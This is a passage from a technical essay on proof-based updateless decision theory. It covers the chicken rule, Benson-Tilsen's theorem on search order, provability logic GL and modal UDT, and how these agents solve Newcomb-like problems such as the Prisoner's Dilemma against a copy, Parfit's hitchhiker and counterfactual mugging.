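*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that the chicken rule is a hack that a spurious proof can get around. For example, an agent might always picture a number just before choosing it. From scans of its brain, it might prove that it will picture 5, without first proving that it will choose 5. It might also prove that if it chose 10, it would have pictured 10. It could then derive a contradiction, and hence any payoff, from the assumption that it takes the $10. This does not defeat the oracle version, because the two facts together imply A() ≠ 10, and the oracle detects any proof of that, however indirect. The agent would then take the $10 at once, so a sound system cannot prove both facts. The objection does apply to an agent that checks for disproofs less thoroughly than it searches for payoffs. The post also objects more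 broadly that the chicken rule excludes one kind of contradiction but does not explain what a correct counterfactual would be.

### Trying the best payoff first

An agent can get the same protection without an explicit chicken rule by searching for proofs of the highest payoffs first. Let M be the highest possible payoff, and suppose the agent first checks, for every action, whether PA proves that the action yields M. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, it would also prove that this action yields M, and the agent would record M for it. Since no recorded payoff could be higher, the agent would take some action with M recorded, and because PA is sound, it would receive M. Misleading proofs of this kind can therefore arise only when the agent gets the best possible payoff anyway. The versions of these agents in provability logic also search from best to worst.

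Benson-Tilsen proved what happens under every other order. The agent has finitely many actions and a halting oracle. For each action, it tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first that PA proves. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, breaking ties in favor of the higher-numbered action. The payoff depends only on the action, and PA can prove each action's true payoff. The oracle makes the two starred steps in the earlier derivation automatic, because the agent finds the first provable payoff in its list whenever one exists.

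For an action a, let f(a) be the payoff the agent tries first and u(a) the true payoff. The agent always records one of these two. If PA proves any payoff for a other than u(a), it proves two different payoffs for a, and therefore that the agent does not take a. PA then proves every payoff for a, so the agent records f(a), which it tries first.

The theorem uses two definitions, in which the tie-break also decides which of two equal payoffs counts as higher:

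- Action b *dominates* action a if u(b) and f(b) are both higher than f(a).
- An action is *safe* if it dominates every action with a higher true payoff, and no action with a lower true payoff dominates it.

Benson-Tilsen's theorem states that there is always exactly one safe action, and that the agent takes it.

If b dominates a, Löb's theorem implies that the agent does not take a, even if a has the higher true payoff. Suppose PA proved that the agent does not take a. The agent would then record f(a) for a and either f(b) or u(b) for b. Both possible values for b are higher than f(a), so the agent would not take a. This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent does not take a, and the agent indeed does not.

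The agent can take a worse action only if that action dominates every better one. If it takes a, soundness ensures that it has recorded the true payoff u(a). To reject a better action b, it must have recorded a misleadingly low payoff f(b). If f(a) were lower than f(b), the agent would not take a, by a similar argument from Löb's theorem. So f(a) must also be higher than f(b), which means that a dominates b.

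Now take the two bills, and suppose the search starts at 0 for the $10 bill and at 10 for the $5 bill. The true payoff of the $5 is 5 and its first-tried payoff is 10. Both are higher than 0, so taking the $5 dominates taking the $10, and the agent takes the $5. If both searches start at 10, the $5 bill no longer dominates, because its true payoff of 5 is not higher than 10. Taking the $10 is then the safe action, and the agent takes it. The same calculation gives the result for other starting points:

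| First payoff tried for $5 | First payoff tried for $10 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | the bill favoured by the tie-break |
| 0 | 10 | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | $10 |

The fourth row shows that both bills can succeed in this problem even if a search does not start at the highest payoff. But the agent would have to know which bill was better before choosing the order. Benson-Tilsen's corollary is that an agent that knows only the available actions and possible payoffs can guarantee the best result only by starting every search at the highest possible payoff, or at a symbol ∞ that counts as higher than any payoff. Starting at ∞ amounts to the chicken rule, since PA can prove that an action yields an impossible payoff only by proving that the agent does not take it.

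To see why a lower start is risky, suppose a is the action with the lowest f, and some possible payoff y is higher than f(a). If another action b truly pays y, then b dominates a, and the agent will never take a, even if a pays far more than y. This argument only works if there is a possible payoff above y, so the corollary has small exceptions when the list of payoffs is short. For example, if the only payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and ties go to the $10 bill, the search for the $10 bill can safely start at 5 while the search for the other action starts at 10. The other action could dominate the $10 bill only if it truly paid 10, and then the agent would lose nothing by taking it.

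### Giving up self-knowledge

Benson-Tilsen did not consider the chicken rule wholly satisfactory, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. Without the rule, its formal system could prove something true about its choice. The rule prevents this by making the agent act contrary to any such prediction. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule does not carry over easily to agents that use probabilities, for which *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes occasional random actions as the analogous fix.

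Another way to avoid spurious proofs is to stop the agent from reasoning about its actual self. In *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, the agent instead considers a modified copy whose answer in the present situation is fixed at 5 or 10. The agent can easily prove the payoffs of such copies, and Löb's theorem causes no trouble. But as a reply to the proposal points out, this is essentially the intervention used in causal decision theory, and it may fail in other problems that proof-based agents were meant to solve. Benson-Tilsen considered a similar method, in which the agent proves what would happen if various policies replaced it, but set it aside for a related reason. The aim was to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction, which requires the agent to work out what follows from its own output.

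Benson-Tilsen offered the theorem as "some small evidence" that agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs may have to limit their self-knowledge in this way. The evidence is weaker for agents that start at the highest possible payoff than for those that start at ∞. In the two-bill problem, suppose that no payoff can exceed 10 and that the agent breaks ties in favour of the $10 bill. PA can prove that the agent will record 10 for the $10 bill and that no other action can score higher, so PA proves A() = 10. It then proves the spurious implication "A() = 5 → U() = 10", but this only ties the two bills at 10, so the agent still takes the $10 bill.

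## How are these agents written in provability logic?

The arguments about the two bills and Newcomb's problem used very little arithmetic. They relied on which statements PA proves, what it proves about its own proofs, and Löb's theorem. Provability logic keeps these and leaves out the rest of arithmetic. An agent becomes a short formula, and we can find out what it does by filling in a table of truth values instead of inventing a new argument for each problem.

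In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues used provability logic to study programs that play games against each other. Slepnev then applied it to proof-based UDT in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2014), and Fallenstein worked through the translation step by step in *From halting oracles to modal logic*.

### The logic GL

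Provability logic is usually called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas consist of variables p, q, …, the contradiction ⊥, the ordinary connectives and the box □. (⊤ abbreviates ¬⊥, which is always true.) GL includes every tautology of ordinary propositional logic and two further kinds of axiom:

- □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). If PA proves an implication and its left side, it proves the right side.
- □(□φ → φ) → □φ. This is Löb's theorem, stated inside the logic.

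GL has two rules of inference. The first lets us infer ψ from φ and φ → ψ. The second lets us infer □φ from φ, but only when φ is a theorem. GL does not prove φ → □φ in general, because a true statement need not have a proof.

Provability logic proves □φ → □□φ, which expresses that PA can check its own proofs. This follows from applying Löb's axiom to φ ∧ □φ. If PA proves φ, it also proves that if φ ∧ □φ is provable, then φ ∧ □φ is true. By the axiom, PA then proves φ ∧ □φ, and therefore □φ.

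GL cannot include the principle □φ → φ, which logics of knowledge normally have because whatever one knows is true. For φ = ⊥, the principle would be □⊥ → ⊥. The second rule would then give □(□⊥ → ⊥), Löb's axiom would give □⊥, and ⊥ would follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb's axiom first appeared in modal form in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not consider arithmetic.

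A translation of a GL formula into arithmetic replaces each variable with a sentence of arithmetic, keeps the connectives and turns □ into "PA proves". Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves all its translations. It is straightforward to show that PA proves every translation of a GL theorem, since PA proves the translations of the axioms and is closed under both rules. The converse is much harder. For every formula that GL does not prove, Solovay constructed sentences of arithmetic for which PA fails to prove the translation. For example, GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p, so by Solovay's theorem there is a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes.

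A closed formula, one without variables, has only one translation, so GL proves the formula exactly when PA proves the translation. Fallenstein points out in *A primer on provability logic* (2014) that one therefore doesn't need to memorise the axioms of GL, because one can argue informally about what PA proves and carry the result over. GL has the advantage over PA of being decidable, which means a program can determine, for every formula, whether GL proves it. GL also describes what many other formal systems can prove about their own proofs, so the choice of PA matters little.

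### Fixed points

The first section described a program that returns 1 if PA proves that it returns 1. With p for "the program returns 1", its code amounts to the equation p ↔ □p, in which p appears on both sides. The fixed point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, solves such equations. If every occurrence of p in φ(p) is inside a box, then there is a formula H, containing only variables of φ(p) other than p, such that GL proves H ↔ φ(H). H is called a fixed point of φ, and it is unique up to equivalence provable in GL.

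For p ↔ □p, the fixed point is ⊤, which agrees with the earlier conclusion that the program returns 1. For p ↔ ¬□p, the equation that Gödel's sentence satisfies, the fixed point is ¬□⊥, so Gödel's sentence is provably equivalent to the consistency of PA.

The boxes are essential. The equation p ↔ ¬p has no solution, and every formula solves p ↔ p.

Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* gives a quick method for equations with only one box. The first step is to replace the whole box with ⊤ and simplify. The second is to return to the original equation and substitute the result for p inside the box. In p ↔ ¬□(q → p), for instance, the first step gives ¬⊤, which is ⊥, and the second gives ¬□(q → ⊥), which simplifies to ¬□¬q. Equations with several boxes need repeated applications of the same idea.

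Barasz and colleagues show that the uniqueness of solutions extends to all sentences of arithmetic, not just those that come from modal formulas. If the unknown in an equation always appears inside a box, and PA proves that two sentences satisfy the equation, then PA also proves that the sentences are equivalent. A formula of GL can therefore replace a statement about a program's output once PA has proved that both solve the same equation.

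### From a program to a formula

Slepnev starts with an agent that either acts or does not, in a world that turns out either well or badly. A is the sentence "the agent acts" and O is the sentence "the outcome is good". The agent acts exactly when PA proves that acting leads to the good outcome:

A ↔ □(A → O)

O may depend on A. The method for a single box solves four simple cases. Replacing the box with ⊤ makes A equal to ⊤, and substituting ⊤ for A inside the box gives the formula in the second column.

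| O is defined as | A is equivalent to | Does the agent act? | Is the outcome good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | □(⊤ → ⊤), or ⊤ | yes | yes |
| ⊥ | □(⊤ → ⊥), or □⊥ | no | no |
| A | □(⊤ → ⊤), or ⊤ | yes | yes |
| ¬A | □(⊤ → ⊥), or □⊥ | no | yes |

Since PA is consistent, □⊥ is false, and the agent does not act in the second and fourth cases. The outcome is bad only in the second case, where nothing the agent does could make it good. In the fourth case, acting would make the outcome bad. PA cannot prove that the agent refrains, however, because ¬A is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent.

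Slepnev called this dependence of O on A "logical causality". A and O are fixed sentences about the natural numbers, and neither causes the other in the ordinary sense, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does not cause 2 + 2 = 4. A commenter objected that the name suggests an account of arbitrary mathematical suppositions, such as "what if π were 3?", whereas the method covers only suppositions about the agent's own action.

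Fallenstein's tutorial connects such formulas to actual programs. In the following example, `Provable` consults a halting oracle to find out whether PA proves the quoted statement:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10
    return 5

def A():
    if Provable("A() == 1 → U() == 10"):
        return 1
    if Provable("A() == 2 → U() == 10"):
        return 2
    return 2
```

Let p be "A() = 1" and q be "U() = 10". The agent returns 1 exactly when its first test succeeds, since otherwise it returns 2 whether or not the second succeeds. So PA can prove p ↔ □(p → q) from the agent's code, and q ↔ p from the code of U. Together these give p ↔ □(p → p). The closed formula ⊤ solves the same equation, because PA proves ⊤ → ⊤. By uniqueness, PA proves that p is equivalent to ⊤, so the program returns 1 and receives 10.

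The uniqueness theorem applies only if PA proves that the program's output satisfies the equation. Fallenstein stresses that an intuitive match between the formula and the program is not enough. The proof is easy for an agent that asks the oracle a fixed, finite list of questions, because PA can derive the equation directly from the code.

### Universes and agents as lists of formulas

One sentence is enough to describe a choice between two actions. For larger problems, Fallenstein uses lists of formulas:

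- An *agent* is a list of closed formulas A₁, …, Aₘ, where Aᵢ means that the agent takes action i.
- A *universe* is a list of closed formulas U₁, …, Uₙ, where Uⱼ means that the j-th best outcome occurs.
- A *decision problem* is a universe with a slot for an agent, a list P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a) in which a stands for the variables a₁, …, aₘ.
- A *decision theory* is an agent with a slot for a universe, a list T₁(u), …, Tₘ(u) in which u stands for u₁, …, uₙ.

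GL must prove that exactly one formula in each list is true, but it need not prove which one. For example, □⊥ and ¬□⊥ would make an acceptable agent, although PA can prove neither of them.

The formulas of a decision theory must also be fully modalized, which means that every variable occurs inside a box. This is because the agent can only reason about the universe through proofs. The formulas of a decision problem need not be fully modalized, because the universe program can run the agent.

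Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem broke this rule by taking both boxes if the universe returned $1,000,000 and one box otherwise. Since the universe returns $1,000,000 exactly when the agent takes one box, the agent would take one box exactly when it did not. If the agent and the universe were programs, they would call each other forever.

If the decision theory is fully modalized, this cannot happen. Putting P(a) in place of u in T(u) leaves every aᵢ inside a box, even if it had no box around it in P. The fixed point theorem also holds for several equations at once, so there is an agent A for which GL proves Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P(A)) for every i. The resulting universe is U = P(A). A and U are unique up to provable equivalence, so every modal decision theory has a definite action and a definite outcome in every modal decision problem.

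A decision problem may contain boxes too, for example if a predictor looks for proofs about the agent instead of running it. A problem with no boxes around the agent's variables is extensional, meaning that the outcome depends only on the action taken.

### Modal UDT

Modal UDT is proof-based UDT in this setting. It searches through outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome it goes through the actions in a fixed order:

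```
for each outcome j, from best to worst:
    for each action i, in order:
        if PA proves "Aᵢ → Uⱼ":
            take action i and stop
take the default action
```

To write this as a formula, call a pair (j′, i′) earlier than (j, i) if the search reaches it first. For every action i other than the default,

Aᵢ ↔ ⋁ⱼ [ □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ) ∧ ⋀ ¬□(Aᵢ′ → Uⱼ′) ],

where the large ⋁ joins the cases for all outcomes j with "or", and the large ⋀ joins the conditions for all earlier pairs (j′, i′) with "and". In words, the agent takes action i if, for some outcome j, PA proves that i leads to j and proves none of the implications that the search tests earlier. The formula for the default action has one extra case, in which PA proves none of the implications at all. Either some pair is the first to succeed or no pair succeeds, so exactly one of the formulas is true.

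These formulas contain variables for the agent's own actions as well as for the universe. The action variables appear only inside boxes, so the fixed point theorem can eliminate them. The resulting formulas contain only the variables for the universe, as the definition of a decision theory requires.

In Slepnev's original wording, the agent first collects every provable implication from an action to an outcome, then picks the action with the best outcome on the list. There are finitely many such implications, so Fallenstein could turn the procedure into a formula by brute force. The formula for action i is built by listing every possible set of provable implications, running the procedure on each set, and joining with "or" the descriptions of the sets that lead to action i. With two actions and four outcomes there are eight implications and 256 sets, so writing the formula by hand is tedious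 but mechanical.

Neither version of modal UDT contains the chicken rule. According to the discussion of Slepnev's post, the oracle agent of 2011 needed the rule because it looked for only one payoff per action. Both versions of modal UDT consider every outcome and give priority to the best, which protects the agent in the same way as starting each search at the highest payoff. PA can still prove spurious implications, but only if the agent obtains the best outcome on its list anyway.

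### Calculating level by level

No ordinary computer can run modal UDT, which needs an oracle. A computer can still work out what modal UDT would do, because there is a simple way to evaluate closed formulas of GL. Imagine an endless row of levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and give each formula a truth value at each level by three rules:

1. ⊥ is false at every level.
2. The connectives follow their usual truth tables, using the values at the same level.
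3. □φ is true at level n if φ is true at every level below n.

There are no levels below 0, so every box is true at level 0, whatever is inside it. The simplest formulas come out as follows:

| Level | □⊥ | □□⊥ | □□□⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | true |
| 3 and above | false | false | false |

At level 0, PA proves a contradiction. At level 1, PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. Because PA is sound, no level describes the real situation exactly, but higher levels match it for formulas with more deeply nested boxes.

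Two rules turn the table into information about PA:

- PA proves a closed formula exactly when the formula is true at every level.
- A closed formula is actually true exactly when it is true at all sufficiently high levels.

The first rule comes from the standard models of GL, which are finite branching trees of "worlds". A box is true in a world if its content is true in every world further along the branches from it. The branching matters only for formulas with variables, not for closed ones. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026), which formalises the subject for a computer proof checker, includes the theorem that restricting the models to a single line makes no additional closed formula provable.

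The second rule follows from a normal form theorem, which the chapter *On GL* in Boolos's textbook *The Logic of Provability* describes as one of the oldest results in the subject. Every closed formula is provably equivalent to one built from ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on using only the ordinary connectives. These building blocks are all false, since PA is sound, and each is also false from some level on. The formula therefore has its real truth value at every level high enough for all its building blocks to be false.

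The method also works on equations, before anyone has found their fixed points. If A appears only inside boxes on the right-hand side, then its value at each level depends only on its values at lower levels, so one can start at level 0 and work upwards. Take the agent A ↔ □(A → O) again, with O ↔ ¬A:

- At level 0 the box is true, so A is true and O is false.
- At level 1 the box requires A → O to be true at level 0. It is false there, so A is false and O is true.
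- At level 2 the box requires A → O to be true at levels 0 and 1. It still fails at level 0, so A is false again, and the same happens at every higher level.

A has the same values as □⊥, so the two are equivalent, as in the earlier table. A is false from level 1 on, so the agent does not act and the outcome is good. But PA does not prove ¬A, because ¬A is false at level 0.

A box that is false at one level stays false at every higher level, because the level where its content failed is still below. Each box can therefore change its value only once. If no box changes between one level and the next, the formulas inside the boxes don't change either, so all later levels are the same. An equation with k different boxes therefore settles by level k at the latest, and the evaluation can stop there.

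*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes a computer program that uses models of this kind to calculate the actions of game-playing agents. Deciding formulas of GL is very slow in the worst case, but Fallenstein reported that the program was fast enough to check the examples in the original paper. Fallenstein and Nate Soares extended it to modal UDT in 2015.

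### Newcomb's problem, level by level

In Newcomb's problem, let A₁ mean that the agent takes only the opaque box, and A₂ that it takes both. Exactly one of them is true, so A₂ is equivalent to ¬A₁. As before, the predictor runs the agent and is never wrong. From best to worst, the four outcomes are:

- U₁, the agent receives $1,001,000. This requires a wrong prediction, so U₁ ↔ ⊥.
- U₂, the agent receives $1,000,000. U₂ ↔ A₁.
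- U₃, the agent receives $1,000. U₃ ↔ A₂.
- U₄, the agent receives nothing. This also requires a wrong prediction, so U₄ ↔ ⊥.

Modal UDT searches for a proof of A₁ → U₁, then of A₂ → U₁, and then of A₁ → U₂. The third implication amounts to A₁ → A₁, which PA proves, so the search never goes past it and the default action does not matter.

Because U₁ is impossible, the first two tests amount to the chicken rule, as in the search that started at ∞. The agent takes one box if PA proves that it won't. Failing that, it takes both if PA proves that it will take one. If PA proves neither, the agent takes one box. As a formula:

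A₁ ↔ □¬A₁ ∨ ¬□A₁

This has two different boxes, so it settles by level 2. Here are the results of the three tests at each level:

| Level | □(A₁ → U₁) | □(A₂ → U₁) | □(A₁ → U₂) | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | one box | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | false | true | true | both boxes | $1,000 |
| 2 and above | false | false | true | one box | $1,000,000 |

At level 0 every box is true. The first test succeeds, and the agent takes one box.

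At level 1, the agent's tests depend only on what is true at level 0. The agent took one box there without receiving $1,001,000, so A₁ → U₁ is false at level 0 and the first test fails. The second test succeeds because the agent did not take both boxes at level 0, which makes A₂ → U₁ vacuously true. Because of this spurious implication, the agent takes both boxes at level 1.

At level 2, the tests depend on both levels 0 and 1. The first test still fails because of level 0. The second also fails, because at level 1 the agent took both boxes and received only $1,000. The third test succeeds, so the agent takes one box. The same test succeeds at every higher level.

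Since A₁ is true from level 2 on, modal UDT takes one box and receives $1,000,000. PA cannot prove this, because A₁ is false at level 1. Every closed formula with this pattern of values is equivalent to □□⊥ → □⊥. If PA proved that formula, then by Löb's theorem it would prove its own inconsistency.

The table also shows that PA can prove that the agent takes one box once the axiom ¬□□⊥ is added, because this axiom is false at levels 0 and 1 and true from level 2 on. The axiom states that PA remains consistent when "PA is consistent" is added to it. Commenters on Slepnev's 2011 agent had arrived at the same condition for the second check of the chicken rule.

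If the agent tests taking both boxes before it tests taking one, it takes both boxes at level 0 and one box from level 1 on, so A₁ is equivalent to ¬□⊥. The agent's real action is still to take one box, but the consistency of PA is now enough to prove this.

Removing the two impossible payoffs from the list makes a bigger difference to what PA can prove. If the agent tests one-boxing first, its first test is now for A₁ → A₁, which succeeds at every level. PA then proves both that the agent takes one box and the spurious implication that taking both boxes would pay $1,000,000. The agent never acts on that implication, because it has already found an action that provably pays as much.

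## Which Newcomb-like problems do these agents solve?

The proof that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem uses few facts about the problem. PA proves a payoff for each action from the text of U, and the agent's design prevents misleading proofs of a higher payoff. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* notes that the argument extends easily to other simple problems. The results below hold for the oracle agent with the chicken rule, for modal UDT, and for Slepnev's 2010 agent if its length limit is large enough.

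### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without communicating. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. When the opponent is an exact copy of the agent, the universe program calls A for both moves:

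```
def payoff(mine, theirs):
    if mine == "C":
        return 2 if theirs == "C" else 0
    return 3 if theirs == "C" else 1

def U():
    return payoff(A(), A())
```

Both calls return the same move, so PA proves two implications from the text of U:

- A() = C → U() = 2
- A() = D → U() = 1

The agent cooperates and receives 2. A causal decision theorist treats the opponent's move as fixed, like the prediction in Newcomb's problem, and defects because defecting yields 1 more whatever the opponent does. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that many decision theorists consider defection rational even against a perfect copy. They think a theory that recommends defection fails to identify the best available action, since one copy cannot cooperate while the other defects.

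This problem has the same logical structure as Newcomb's problem, with different numbers. The payoffs 3 and 0 are impossible, 2 occurs exactly when the agent cooperates, and 1 occurs exactly when it defects. The same four formulas describe Newcomb's payoffs of $1,001,000, nothing, $1,000,000 and $1,000, respectively. The level-by-level table therefore applies unchanged, and modal UDT defects at level 1 and cooperates from level 2 on.

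U does not include the copy's payoff, so the agent does not cooperate out of concern for its copy. Against a program that always cooperates, the agent defects because PA proves A() = D → U() = 3.

If the opponent is B, a copy of A written differently, then U returns payoff(A(), B()). As with the differently written predictor in Newcomb's problem, the agent cooperates if PA proves A() = B(). Scrambling the whole universe program doesn't change this, as long as PA proves the scrambled version equivalent to the original. In the discussion of *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev called the requirement that the equivalence be derivable from the program's text "a very strong condition".

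### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a traveller stranded in a desert. A driver who is very good at reading people offers a lift to town in exchange for payment on arrival, but will drive off alone if the traveller is not going to pay. Let the rescue be worth 1,000,000 and the fare 1,000, and let A return 1 to pay and 2 to refuse:

```
def U():
    if A() != 1:                 # the driver's prediction
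        return 0
    if A() == 1:                 # the choice in town
        return 1000000 - 1000
    return 1000000
```

PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 999,000 and A() = 2 → U() = 0, so the agent pays.

Unlike in Newcomb's problem, the traveller already knows the outcome of the prediction when the time comes to pay. In town, refusing seems to save 1,000 without losing anything, and causal decision theory recommends it. A commenter on *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), which Slepnev posted as cousin_it, noted that an updateless agent pays even though the rescue has "already happened".

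Suppose the agent added "the driver picked me up" to its axioms on reaching town. According to U, the driver picks the agent up only if A() = 1, so the enlarged system proves A() ≠ 2. An agent with the chicken rule would then immediately refuse to pay. An agent that tries the best payoffs first would find a spurious proof that refusing yields 1,000,000, and would also refuse. The driver, who predicts by running the same program with the same axiom, would foresee the refusal and drive off, so the axiom would be false. The agent avoids this by reasoning about U without assuming that it has reached town.

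### Counterfactual mugging and known chances

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which the observation is bad news. Omega, a predictor that never errs or lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. The agent learns that the coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100.

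The agents described so far search for a proof of one definite payoff, and here the payoff depends on a coin. But the chance is known, so the universe program can compute both cases and return their average:

```
def U():
    tails = -100 if A() == 1 else 0      # the request
    heads = 10000 if A() == 1 else 0     # the prediction
    return (tails + heads) / 2
```

Here A() = 1 means that the agent pays when asked. PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 4,950 and A() = 2 → U() = 0, so the agent pays. The coin has become ordinary arithmetic inside U, and the proof search needs no notion of probability. (This treats dollars as the quantity whose average the agent wants to maximise.)

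People disagree about this verdict more than about the hitchhiker's. The traveller who pays has been rescued, whereas the agent that pays Omega gets nothing in return. Nesov grants that paying looks absurd after the coin has landed. Someone who knew of the game beforehand could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they refused to pay, but the agent first hears of the game after the toss. One commenter defended paying by imagining that Omega instead announces that it would have paid $10,000 had it not predicted a refusal. Anyone would then wish to be the sort of person who pays, which means paying when the coin lands the other way. Another commenter objected that in the case as described, the coin has already settled which outcome the agent faces.

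The proofs do not settle this dispute, because U already gives both sides of the coin equal weight. Someone who thinks only the actual side matters would write a program that returns −100 if A() = 1 and 0 otherwise, and the same agent would refuse to pay. In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, Slepnev describes the weights of the possible universes as fixed from the start, whichever way the coin lands.

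The verdict also depends on what else U contains. A commenter on Nesov's post invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a disposition to pay is worth $4,950(1 − p) and a disposition to refuse is worth $10,000p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. The agent can do this calculation only if someone has put p into its program.

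Averaging also handles imperfect copies, such as Soares and Fallenstein's opponent, which copies the agent's move 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. A universe program that averages over these cases gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for defecting, so the agent cooperates. If the opponent matches the agent's move with probability q, the averages are 2q and 3 − 2q, so cooperating is better when q exceeds 3/4. Soares and Fallenstein also imagine an AI system in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict its move with 90% accuracy. If the programmers cooperate exactly when they predict cooperation, cooperating averages 1.8 and defecting averages 1.2.

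### Choosing a whole policy

In Parfit's hitchhiker the agent makes a choice only in town, and in counterfactual mugging only after tails, so a single output of A covers everything the agent has to decide. In 2010 Wei Dai found a problem where a single output is not enough. Omega copies the agent and labels one copy 1 and the other 2. Each copy sees its own label and chooses option x or option y, without communicating. Each receives $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

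In Dai's original theory, an agent looks for the best output in response to the label it observes. The copy that sees label 1 therefore has to work out what its choosing x implies about the other copy. If it implies that the other copy also chooses x, then by symmetry choosing y implies that the other chooses y, and both options appear to be worth nothing. If it implies that the other copy chooses y, then by symmetry choosing y implies that the other chooses x, and both options appear to be worth $10. Either way, the copy breaks the tie in some fixed way, say by choosing x. The other copy reasons the same way and also chooses x, so neither gets anything.

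A proof-based agent has the same problem in a simpler form. The payoff depends on both A(1) and A(2), the outputs for the two labels. "A(1) = x" does not determine A(2), so no payoff follows from it directly. The problem would remain without the tie. If the copies received $20 each when copy 1 chose x and copy 2 chose y, and $10 each for the reverse, there would be a unique best outcome, but "A(1) = x" would still not imply any payoff.

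Dai's correction, known as UDT 1.1, is to choose a policy before looking at the label. In the proof-based setting, A can return the whole policy as its output, and the universe program looks up what each copy does:

```
def U():
    policy = A()
    return 10 if policy[1] != policy[2] else 0
```

There are four policies, and PA proves the payoff of each directly from this program:

| Choice at label 1 | Choice at label 2 | Each copy receives |
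|---|---|---|
| x | x | $0 |
| x | y | $10 |
| y | x | $10 |
| y | y | $0 |

The two best policies tie, but this no longer matters because both copies run the same program and so break the tie the same way. Both might settle on the policy of choosing x at label 1 and y at label 2. Each then takes the action for its own label, so they choose differently.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a compact formal statement of both versions. In UDT 1.1, Dai's mathematical intuition considers a whole mapping f from inputs to outputs instead of a single output. The algorithm finds the mapping f* that maximises

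Σ M(f, E) · V(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability of the execution histories E if the algorithm implements f, and V and the sum are as in Dai's original formula. On receiving input X, the algorithm returns f*(X). As McAllister points out, finding f* does not depend on any input, so the algorithm only has to do it once. The number of mappings grows quickly, however. With two actions and ten possible observations there are already 1,024.

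One could also make the original version work by choosing a suitable mathematical intuition for it. Suppose copy 1 expects copy 2 to choose y whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 expects copy 1 to choose x. Each then chooses correctly, and both expectations come true. But the original theory doesn't supply these expectations. The programmer has to know the solution first, and could just as easily supply expectations that make the agent lose.

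### Where the method gives no answer

The agent can average over outcomes only if the universe program specifies their probabilities. If the coin in counterfactual mugging had an unknown bias, the payoff for paying would depend on that bias, and the agent could not prove that it equals any particular number. The programmer could insert a best guess, but the agent would then treat the guess as part of the definition of its payoff. A commenter on *Another attempt to explain UDT* observed that even the equal weights for heads and tails are a judgement of this kind. In the general theory, the weights come from an uncomputable prior over all programs, and people assume they are equal because they see no reason to expect otherwise. The 80% opponent involves a similar simplification. A real opponent's mistakes come from its particular way of reasoning about the agent, and there may be no coin toss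 inside U that describes them correctly.

Uncertainty about logic causes trouble even without chance events. In the same discussion, Slepnev proposed a choice between $5 and $10, with an extra $1 whichever the agent takes if anyone ever proves PA inconsistent. Taking the $10 is better, but PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that this action pays exactly $10. If PA is sound, it will not prove that the action pays $11 either. An agent that needs to prove an exact payoff for each action therefore cannot do so. Nesov answered that the agent should also accept weaker conclusions. PA proves that one action pays $5 or $6 and the other pays $10 or $11, which is enough to choose.

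A reply to Nesov changed the numbers so that the two ranges of payoffs overlap. One action pays $5, or $11 if anyone ever proves P ≠ NP. The other pays $10, or $15 if anyone ever proves P = NP. Someone who thinks a proof of P ≠ NP is far more likely than a proof of P = NP would prefer the first action, but that preference depends on probabilities for mathematical statements, which the proof-based agent does not assign. Soares and Fallenstein add that conditional probabilities would not immediately help, because an agent that computed its expected payoff given "A() = a" would be conditioning on an event of probability zero whenever it does not take a.

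Games with other players are a further difficulty. In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev and Nesov considered whether the work was ready to write up. They had a satisfactory account of problems where easy proofs link actions to payoffs. Games between identical programs with identical payoffs were trivial, games between different programs were moderately difficult, and they had "no foothold at all" on games with unequal payoffs. Their account also didn't cover predictors that reason about the agent by proof.

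It may seem strange that unequal payoffs should matter so much. Suppose one player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are slightly different, but defecting is still tempting and mutual cooperation is still better for both than mutual defection. The players now maximise different quantities, so they are no longer copies. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* tried to recover cooperation with Löb's theorem:

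1. Suppose there is a short proof that A cooperates exactly when B does.
2. Each player can then prove that cooperating leads to mutual cooperation and defecting to mutual defection.
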